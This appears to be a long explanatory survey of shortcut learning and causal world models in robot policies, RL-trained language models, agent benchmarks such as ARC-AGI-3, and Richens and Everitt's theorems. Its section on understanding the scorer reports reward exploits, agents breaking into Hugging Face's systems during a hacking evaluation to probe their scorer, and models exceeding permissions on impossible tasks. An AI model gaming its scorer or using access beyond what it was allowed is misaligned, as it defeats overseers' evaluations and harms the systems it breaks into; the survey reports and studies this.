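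The researchers chose the prompt for each condition by trying ten sets of examples on episodes with the two familiar features and keeping the best. The examples always tested colour, shape and texture in that order. In another version, the player in the examples stopped testing once it had found the right feature, so when texture was never the right feature, no example tested it. The model then did drastically worse on texture. The model could apply an experimental routine to a feature that had never mattered in the examples, but this is weaker evidence that it could design its own experiment.

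Lampinen and colleagues note that their graphs were small and that few experiments were possible. They do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models that also train through interaction to develop more robust causal strategies.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

Robot control is a practical test of imitation because many robot models learn from recorded demonstrations. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million demonstrations. In a simulation, they told three models to put a spoon on a towel, but all three tried to pick up a Coke can.

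The two tasks came from different datasets in the collection. Research groups had recorded these datasets separately, often with their own robots, rooms and camera positions. Most of the 27 datasets that Xing and colleagues analysed contained fewer than ten tasks, and hardly any tasks appeared in more than one dataset. A model can therefore often identify the task from the background without using the instruction.

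Xing and colleagues express the strength of such a correlation as a number between 0 and 1. For two equally large datasets with no camera viewpoints or tasks in common, it is

Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the correlation is 1, because the viewpoint completely determines the task. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the correlation falls to a third. But the viewpoint still identifies which dataset a demonstration comes from, which rules out half of the tasks, and the datasets have to overlap to remove this clue.

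A second formula puts an upper limit on the correlation between overlapping datasets. The limit reaches zero once the datasets share all their viewpoints and tasks, which is too optimistic because the proportions also matter. Suppose viewpoint A and task A each make up 90% of one dataset and 10% of the other. Even if viewpoint and task are independent within each dataset, A and A occur together in 41% of all demonstrations, compared with 25% if they were independent overall.

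In simulated experiments, three models relied less on viewpoint when each dataset included a wider range of viewpoints or when the two datasets' ranges were closer together. But more variety could also hurt performance. With ten viewpoints instead of two, one for each of ten tasks, one of the models never succeeded with new combinations of task and viewpoint, because the viewpoint now identified the exact task.

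Xing and colleagues also tested π0, a model pretrained on large robot datasets, on a real robot arm. They gave it 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed by the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on a plate, filmed by the right camera. They then swapped the cameras. People scored each trial from 0 for following the instruction to 1 for clearly doing the other task.

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate |
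|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

The success with the third object is more surprising, because the model still never saw the snack bag from the left or the tissue bag from the right. Apparently, the model needed only one object to learn that the camera position did not determine the task. With only ten trials per condition, the exact percentages are uncertain. In a separate test, digitally swapping objects between scenes reduced the shortcut score on the real robot from 0.8 to about 0.25. Xing and colleagues did not try these remedies on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, or identify which shortcuts models learn from it.

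Later work has found similar failures. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models on new combinations of familiar positions and colours. Some models reached for the object in a familiar place and ignored the colour in the instruction. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, report that a robot may lift its gripper even when it has grasped nothing, because lifting always followed closing the gripper in the demonstrations. They add that more demonstrations of the same kind can raise success rates without removing such shortcuts.

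The outcome depends on the model as well as the dataset. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulated viewpoint experiment with several models trained on the same demonstrations, and some took the shortcut far more often than others. SmolVLA, one of the smaller models, did not take it at all. But replacing the part of SmolVLA that processes images and language generally made results worse, and a component that did better on general tests did not protect against the shortcut. In the three models they examined layer by layer, visual information pushed the model towards the wrong task in the early layers, and the models differed in how far the instruction corrected this later.

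Gerigk and colleagues therefore changed the training instead of the data. They added a small network trained to identify the task from the visual information alone, and trained the visual part of the model to make this difficult. The instruction then becomes a more reliable guide to the task than the picture. This reduced, and often eliminated, the use of visual shortcuts in both simulated and real tests. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) also reduced shortcuts by training a model to predict what will happen next in a form that leaves out incidental visual details. Their model succeeded in 69.1% of trials on a test with altered scenes, 11.4 percentage points more than the best alternative.

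## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

The robot models in the previous section learn entirely from demonstrations. Large language models begin in a similar way, by learning to predict text that people wrote. Developers then usually train them further by reinforcement learning, so that they also learn from their own attempts.

### What the training varies

For mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks each final answer and gives 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A popular algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) sets out. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, and GRPO compares their rewards only with one another. In the usual version, the advantage of answer i is

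A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

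The eight answers work like a small randomised trial. Only the prompt influences which answers are drawn, so by Schulte and Poupart's Lemma 1, comparing them is free of confounding.

But all eight answers respond to the same prompt, so the model randomises only its own answers. As with the hockey players' jerseys, the model can learn that a phrase in the prompt is irrelevant only if other prompts separate the phrase from whatever it usually accompanies.

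### A misleading cue and a search tool

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested what happens when the prompts contain such a phrase. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Alibaba, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematical ones, for which Python is useful.

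In each training run, the researchers added a cue to every question of one kind and none to questions of the other kind. Three cues suggested searching: a line that looked like a web index entry, a tag reading "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between special tags, a format common in search systems. Three others suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook. None of the cues gave any information about whether a question required a tool. The researchers trained the model with GRPO for 30 steps of 64 questions each. The model saw each question about twice and answered it eight times each time.

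The test presented each mathematical question with and without the cue, an intervention that training never provided. The table shows how often models searched after training with a cue added to the factual questions. The mathematical training questions came from DeepMath. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems that the model had not trained on.

| Cue | DeepMath, without cue → with cue | GSM8K, without cue → with cue |
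|---|---|---|
| Web index line | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Answer tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| Reference tag | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

Unneeded searches therefore rose by up to 39.2 percentage points. In models trained without cues, adding a cue at test time raised unneeded searches by at most 1.8 points.

The shortcut could easily have been missed from final-answer scores. With the web index line, the model searched on 40.1% of the GSM8K questions but still got 83.0% right, compared with 84.4% without the line. It can ignore a useless search result and solve the problem anyway, and the reward depends only on the final answer. The answer tags lowered GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. Searching cannot explain all of that drop, because the model searched on only 9.5% of the questions.

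The programming cues did not have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues attached them to the mathematical questions during training. When the same cues were then added to factual questions, the model used Python little or no more than a model trained without them. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a shortcut formed only for the tool that the model had learned to use well. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%.

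Competence with a tool was not enough to produce a shortcut, however. When the researchers attached the programming cues to the factual questions, the model still learned to search well, but the cues raised unneeded searches by at most 3.5 points. The cue's meaning also had to suit the tool, presumably because the model already associated web indexes with searching. The conclusion about competence is based on only two tools, which differ in many other ways. A better test would be to train the model until it had mastered the mathematical questions and then check whether a Python shortcut appeared.

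Exceptions in the training data helped less than in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. In one series of runs, Yang and colleagues also attached the answer tags to some mathematical questions. When these made up 20% of the tagged questions, the tags still raised unneeded searches by 11.7 points on DeepMath. At 30%, the effect disappeared, though the exact threshold is uncertain because each setting had only one training run. One likely reason for the difference from CoinRun is that an agent loses reward when it runs past a coin, whereas a model usually loses none when it searches unnecessarily.

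The researchers then had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and they deducted half a point for each unnecessary call. A correct answer with one useless search now earned 0.5 instead of 1, so the reward distinguished between the two rules. The effect of the cues fell to at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on the mathematical questions did not fall. The reported results for this method do not cover factual questions, so they don't show whether the model kept searching when it should. The method also needs a judge that can already identify which questions require which tool, just as the Pong agents needed a person who knew about the shortcut.

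Yang and colleagues compared their models with the untrained model and with models trained without cues, but not with a model trained on the same questions by imitation. Such a model would have seen the same cue beside every recorded search and might have learned the same rule. The study therefore shows that reinforcement learning can produce this shortcut, but not that it does so more readily than passive training.

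### Imitating answers or earning rewards

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, did make such a comparison, though without planting any cues. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the language-model version of behavioural cloning, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded answers. They first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts both text and images, some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or PPO, using the same amount of computation for each.

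One task was a card game in which the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model chose compass directions such as "north" in training, and had to choose relative ones such as "left" in the test. Further tests changed only the visual input.

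| Task and change in the test | Before | After PPO | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Streets as text, relative directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Streets as images, relative directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Streets as images, other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

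The figures for relative directions are the share of correct steps, and the others are the share of problems solved. PPO improved performance in every test, and more SFT reduced it.

The prompt always stated the values of the cards, but these never changed in training, so counting a king as 10 and using the value in the prompt earned the same reward. The reward therefore gave PPO no more basis than SFT for learning the second rule. The model could already follow a new rule some of the time, and PPO probably preserved this ability while SFT overwrote it. Much of the gap between the two methods in the first four tests comes from the drop in performance after SFT. Even the PPO model solved only about one in seven card problems with the new values.

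Other details of the experiment limit the conclusion in the paper's title. PPO failed completely without prior SFT, because the original model's answers were too long and disorganised to earn rewards. It also failed to repair a model that had had too much SFT. The model could also try each problem several times, with feedback from a checker after each attempt. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts in the card game, PPO raised the score under the new values by 5.99 points with ten attempts but by only 0.48 with one. So part of PPO's advantage may come from practice at correcting mistakes, which would fit Ostrovski and colleagues' finding that an agent benefits from data about its own errors.

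A later study, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), accepts that reinforcement learning usually generalises better, but looks for the reason in the data and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples. It also cites evidence that smaller models sometimes reason better after imitating a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues' result may therefore depend on both the training method and which answers the SFT model imitates.

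These findings do not conflict with those of Yang and colleagues. Reinforcement learning could produce fewer shortcuts than imitation and still produce some.

### Better scores from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that a model's improvement does not always come from something the reward has taught it, although comparisons like this one assume that it does. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Before training, it solved 49.4% of them.

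| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (the program tossed a coin) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward contains no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three quarters as much improvement as the correct reward. But random and incorrect rewards generally failed to improve models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, and sometimes made them worse.

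Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to an increase in answers containing Python code. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code, although the model could not run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, a rise equal to roughly half of the observed gain.

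This was only a correlation, since the model might have used code mostly on easier problems. The researchers therefore intervened by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so the benefit depends on what a model already does well.

It is less clear how a random reward could strengthen a habit, since it is just as likely to reward an answer without code. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits each update in GRPO, as it does in PPO. With a typical limit of 20%, rewards stop making a choice more likely once its probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, and penalties stop making it less likely once its probability falls to 0.8 times that value.

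Suppose a choice has a probability of 0.9. If the probability falls below the lower limit of 0.72, only rewards still affect it, and they push it back up. The upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so there is no matching push downward. A choice with a probability of 0.1 has limits of 0.08 and 0.12, and it can reach both. Random rewards can therefore make common choices more common. When the researchers removed clipping, the use of code no longer rose consistently, and scores went up or down by chance.

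Other researchers favour different explanations. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, so Qwen had probably seen many of them before. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that misleading rewards make Qwen models retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. A third group argues that clipping is too weak to explain the gains and that strong models from other families can benefit too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied a model's answers are.

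The starting score may also have been unusually low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports a gain of 19.4% on MATH-500 from only replacing the usual prompt with an irrelevant one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that nobody should claim reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning unless the trained model beats the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

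*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. But all the explanations involve something the model could already do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards. One changed more than the other, which is direct evidence that the starting point matters.

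A random reward is therefore a useful control in studies of causal learning. If a model does as well with a random reward as with a correct one, its improvement does not show that it learned what causes reward. Correct rewards did teach Qwen something more. They had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The random-reward effect is unlikely to explain Chu and colleagues' results, because they used a Llama model.

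### Finding a machine's hidden rule

A language model can also act as an agent that chooses its own tests. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the blicket detector into a text game with four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. At each step, the model could put one object on the machine or take one off, and then learned whether the light was on. After at most 32 steps, it had to say which objects were blickets.

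With N objects and two possible rules, there are 2^(N+1) hypotheses, or 512 for eight objects. The light is either on or off, so a test can at best rule out half of the remaining hypotheses for certain, and identifying the right one may take at least nine tests. The researchers measured the value of a test by how much it reduced uncertainty:

information gain = H(hypotheses before the test) − H(hypotheses after the test)

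A program that always chose the test with the highest expected gain found the blickets every time. The language models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse when the machine required both blickets than when one was enough. The program needed a similar number of steps under both rules, so the second difference came from the models.

To separate choosing tests from interpreting them, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the results of the ideal program's tests. Every model improved when the machine required both blickets, so poor experiments had been part of the problem. But only deepseek-reasoner, a model trained to reason at length, then came close to a perfect score. When it chose its own tests, it sometimes did worse than random choice. GPT-4o chose the most informative tests of any model but still made mistakes with ideal data. Skill at experimenting therefore doesn't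 always come with skill at drawing causal conclusions.

One reason for bad experiments is a tendency to test only cases that should work if the current guess is right. If a model's guess is that either of two objects lights up the machine and it tests only the pair, the light comes on whether one object is enough or both are necessary. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures this tendency by having a model output its current guess between tests, then counting how many of its tests fit the guess and how many do not.

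In a version with three objects, adults and most of the models tended to assume that one blicket was enough to activate the machine, even after evidence that it needed two. Four-year-olds followed the evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up this bias from text written by adults. They reduced it by having a model list many possible rules, treat them all as equally likely, and choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. This method does not change the model's weights, so the model already had much of the necessary ability but did not use it without help.

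These tests do not show what reinforcement learning contributed. A language model may have read about blicket experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues showed that a model trained only to predict text can apply an experimental routine from its prompt. The models tested are also from 2025. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, from 2026, reports perfect scores for every agent in every run when one blicket was enough, but the rule that requires both remained difficult.

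### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a much broader test of whether an agent can discover how something works. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of available actions. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, nobody tells it what the objects are, what the actions do or how to complete a level. Each game has several levels, which share basic rules but add new complications.

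The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original formula for each completed level:

score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 40 actions, an agent that needs 60 scores 44%, and one that needs 200 scores 4%. The original rules capped the score for a level at 100%, while *VISTA* (2026) describes a cap of 115%. Unlike in the blicket game, every experiment that changes the game's state reduces the score, so an agent has to learn a lot from a few tests.

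People solved all 135 games, but every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. By July, official scores had reached 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different results for another OpenAI model, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

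The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with details from TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

| Harness for GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% |
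| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% |
| Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% |

TNW points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that Sol's official score was misleadingly low. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI measured 38.3% when Sol could keep its reasoning and condense old material. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that such settings are fair if they are available to everyone and were not designed for the test.

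The harnesses differ mainly in memory. A model that loses its earlier reasoning may have run the right experiment but no longer have the conclusion it drew. The Standard score therefore partly measures how well a model takes notes, and neither score isolates its ability to experiment.

Both scores are still strong evidence that Astra can find out how new games work. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, which rules out trying everything at random. Astra also wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, producing what ARC Prize calls "compact symbolic world models".

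An agent's score depends on the actions it took, so it doesn't show how the agent represents the rules. In an invented game, for example, a red block might open a door because it is heavy, while every other block is light and blue. An agent that believes red blocks open doors would make the same moves as one that knows heavy blocks do.

The notes are better evidence, although a model could write down a correct rule and then choose its actions without using it. One could test this by changing a rule in the notes and checking whether the agent's next moves change to match. ARC Prize describes the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves as opaque, so it is harder to examine.

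Familiarity with similar games could also raise a score. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, so it cannot have discovered them by experimenting. It scored below Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

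An earlier result with Opus 4.6 is an extreme example of a high score failing to generalise. With a hand-built harness, the model scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's harnesses were not built for particular games, so this result does not explain Astra's score.

### Understanding the scorer too well

A reward exploit, such as pausing Tetris, need not involve a mistake about causes. Shao and colleagues, for example, gave a box reward to any answer in the required box, so a model could get it by boxing a guess. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' model followed a shortcut when it searched because of a web index line.

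One way to tell them apart is to intervene on the behaviour and leave the scorer alone:

effect on reward = E[R | do(behaviour)] − E[R | do(no behaviour)]

If the model drops an unneeded search, it usually earns the same reward, so the search's effect on reward is about zero. If it removes the box around a guess, its reward falls from 1 to 0, so the box's effect is 1. An exploit has a positive effect on reward under the agent's scorer, even if the result is useless to the designers.

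A positive effect does not prove that the model has learned how the scorer works, because training could have reinforced a trick that the model first produced by chance. If the designers fixed the scorer, a model that used the trick out of habit might continue to use it, while one that had learned why the trick worked would stop once it found out about the change.

A case from July 2026 gives stronger evidence of agents' interest in the scorer itself. During a test of their hacking skills, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). This happened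 in an evaluation, not in training, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning had rewarded the same behaviour before. But agents that investigate how they are scored are trying to learn what causes their score, and they may succeed.

Shortcuts and exploits also call for different remedies. More varied prompts can expose a shortcut by separating the cue from the task. But if the same faulty scorer grades every prompt, an exploit works on all of them, so more varied prompts do not help and could even make the model better at exploiting the scorer.

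A model's abilities partly determine whether it finds a fault in the scorer. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model cannot exploit a faulty reward if it is too weak to produce the behaviour that triggers the reward. In one study it cites, a Llama model resisted exploiting a scorer even after the researchers primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did not resist.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test itself. The test measures whether models respect limits, so a model that knows exactly how to manipulate the scorer could still pass.

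## Whether an agent that adapts must have a causal model

An agent that fails after a change to its environment may have relied on a shortcut. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain assumptions, the choices of an agent that does well after every change contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of its environment. Under those assumptions, good habits that don't encode this causal information are not enough to do well after every change.

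A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition. An agent that keeps achieving its goal despite disturbances must take into account whatever affects the goal, and whatever affects those things in turn.

### The task and the changes

Richens and Everitt describe a task by a causal graph that includes the agent's decision D and the utility U, the score the agent tries to maximise. The agent may observe some of the other variables before it decides. Its decision affects the utility directly but does not affect any other variable that influences the utility. For example, a painkiller might relieve a patient's symptoms without changing the underlying disease.

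The changes are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. Such an intervention might fix the variable at a constant, add the same amount to every value, or swap "yes" and "no". A mixture of interventions applies each one with a certain probability. The agent knows which change has occurred, and its regret in expected utility must be at most δ after every change.

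If the regret is zero for every mixture of local interventions, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, including variables the agent never sees. If the regret is small but not zero, the policies determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ. The graph of this approximate model may lack some weak causal links but contains no false ones.

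The result holds for almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment. An exception is a task in which one variable affects how much another fluctuates but not its average, and the best decision depends only on that average. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

### A doctor and two hidden diseases

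One of their examples is a doctor who decides whether to give patients a painkiller. The patients may have disease X, disease Y, both or neither, but nobody can observe the diseases directly. The following numbers are invented. The painkiller is worth −3 points to a patient with neither disease (because of side effects), 1 point with only X, 7 with only Y and 11 with both. Withholding it is worth 0. Half of the patients have X. Since X causes Y, 60% of the patients with X also have Y, compared with 20% of the others.

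An observer knows what the painkiller is worth in each case, but not how common the diseases are or whether one causes the other. The observer sees only the doctor's decisions for different groups of patients.

Suppose a new treatment cures X in everyone before X can cause Y. Only 20% of patients now have Y, so the painkiller's average value is 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 7 = −1, and the doctor stops giving it. The observer can infer from this decision that the average is negative, but not how negative. To find out, the observer mixes in patients who have only Y, for whom the painkiller is worth 7. The doctor cannot tell the patients apart and has to treat them all the same way. If a share q comes from the first group, the average value is 7 − 8q, so the doctor gives the painkiller when q is below 87.5% and withholds it when q is above that.

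At the point where the decision flips, the painkiller's average value is zero. If G is the unknown average in the first group and G′ is the known value in the second, then

q × G + (1 − q) × G′ = 0, so G = −G′ × (1 − q) / q

With q at 0.875 and G′ at 7, G is −1, so 20% of the first group must have Y. The observer can repeat the procedure for three other changes, mixing in patients with neither disease when the doctor's first choice is to give the painkiller.

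| Change | Share at which the decision flips | Average value of the painkiller | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has X | 87.5% | −1 | 20% have Y |
| Everybody has X | 30% | 7 | 60% have Y |
| Nobody has Y | 87.5% | −1 | 50% have X |
| Everybody has Y | 25% | 9 | 50% have X |

Changing X changes how often Y occurs, but changing Y does not affect X, so X causes Y. For larger graphs, the proof works backwards from the utility and uses the links already recovered to find the next ones.

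A doctor who makes small mistakes reveals a less precise model. If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.4 points, the first flip could come between 82.5% and 92.5%. The observer would then estimate that 15% to 24% of patients have Y when nobody has X, and that 48% to 75% have Y when everybody has X. These ranges do not overlap, so the observer can still detect the link between X and Y, but would miss a much weaker one.

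Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables. Even when the regret limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method identified the direction of causation in about 90% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. But they calculated the agents' decisions instead of training agents to make them, so the test shows only that the method tolerates errors.

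### Why one environment is not enough

In the original population, the painkiller is worth 3 points on average, so the best policy is to give it to everybody. If Y caused X instead, with the same number of patients in each of the four groups, the hospital's records would look the same and this policy would still be best. But curing X would then leave 40% of patients with Y, so the painkiller would be worth 1 point on average and the doctor should keep giving it. The doctor therefore needs to know which disease causes the other only if the policy has to adapt to the cure.

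The theorem therefore does not apply to an agent that does well in a single environment, and it does not show that training produces agents that cope with every change. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not determine one, as with the records of the two diseases. An agent that lacks the causal information must exceed the regret limit after some change, but the theorem does not identify that change or show that it is likely. The failures of Atari agents in modified games are consistent with the theorem because those agents did not meet its conditions.

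### How demanding the conditions are

The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, in every mixture. Real robustness tests change far fewer things. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with a smaller range of changes to still have some causal knowledge, but they did not work out how much.

The assumption that the agent knows which change has occurred is less restrictive than it seems. An agent that copes with unknown changes could also cope with known ones by ignoring the extra information, so it would need at least as much causal knowledge.

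A more important limitation is that the proof uses only the agent's policy after each change, not how the agent found it. In one version of the painkiller example, the doctor finds the new policy by trial and error, so the causal information may come from those trials and not from what the doctor knew before. The agent must therefore adapt without retraining for the theorem to show that it already had a causal model.

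The most important restriction for reinforcement learning is the assumption that decisions do not affect the environment, because an agent's actions usually do affect it. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in MultiAgent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) calls this a strong assumption that many real tasks violate. Richens and Everitt made it mainly to simplify the proof and expected the result to hold without it. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version for agents whose actions affect their environment. They also tested a method for extracting the causal knowledge in single-agent and multi-agent settings, but it requires access to optimal policies.

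The observer also has to know the utility function. A doctor who withholds painkillers may believe that Y is rare, or may worry more about side effects than the observer assumes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that an observer cannot infer both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two lead to the same behaviour.

*Math for AI safety* adds that the theorem does not establish how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does so at all. A huge table listing the best decision for every possible change would satisfy the theorem. An observer could reconstruct the causal graph from the table, although looking up an entry involves no causal reasoning. When Richens and Everitt conclude that there is no robust control without "understanding", they mean only that the agent has learned a causal model in the sense that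 one can be reconstructed from its decisions.

Evidence about what happens inside a network has to come from examining the network. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represented the board internally, and when researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike those in its training data.

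### New goals in the same environment

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model, because the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models* (conference version titled *General agents need world models*), Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) tested this idea mathematically for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment.

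A goal here is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a machine and then starting it, or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the whole state, and it can get from any state to any other.

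The proof again looks for the point at which the agent's choice flips. Suppose a machine starts 70% of the time when a robot presses a button. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Turn left, then press the button ten times and have the machine start at most k times.
- Turn right, then press the button ten times and have the machine start more than k times.

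The robot's first turn shows which outcome its policy favours. In ten presses, the chance of at most six starts is 35%, so the best choice is to turn right when k is 6. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so the best choice is to turn left when k is 7. The observer uses this switch at 7 to estimate the probability of a start as (7 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.65. With a hundred presses, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

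If P is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the machine, a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.2 give a maximum error of about 0.07. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent has a δ of 0.9, but if this holds for goals up to a depth of 1,001, the maximum error is still about 0.065. Even a mediocre agent must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. However, its model may be inaccurate for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.01, a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.2 allow an error of up to 0.016, which is larger than the probability.

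By contrast, an agent that pursues only immediate goals may not need such a model. Its choices show which action is best but not how likely that action is to succeed, so nobody can recover the probabilities even from an optimal policy.

### What this model leaves out

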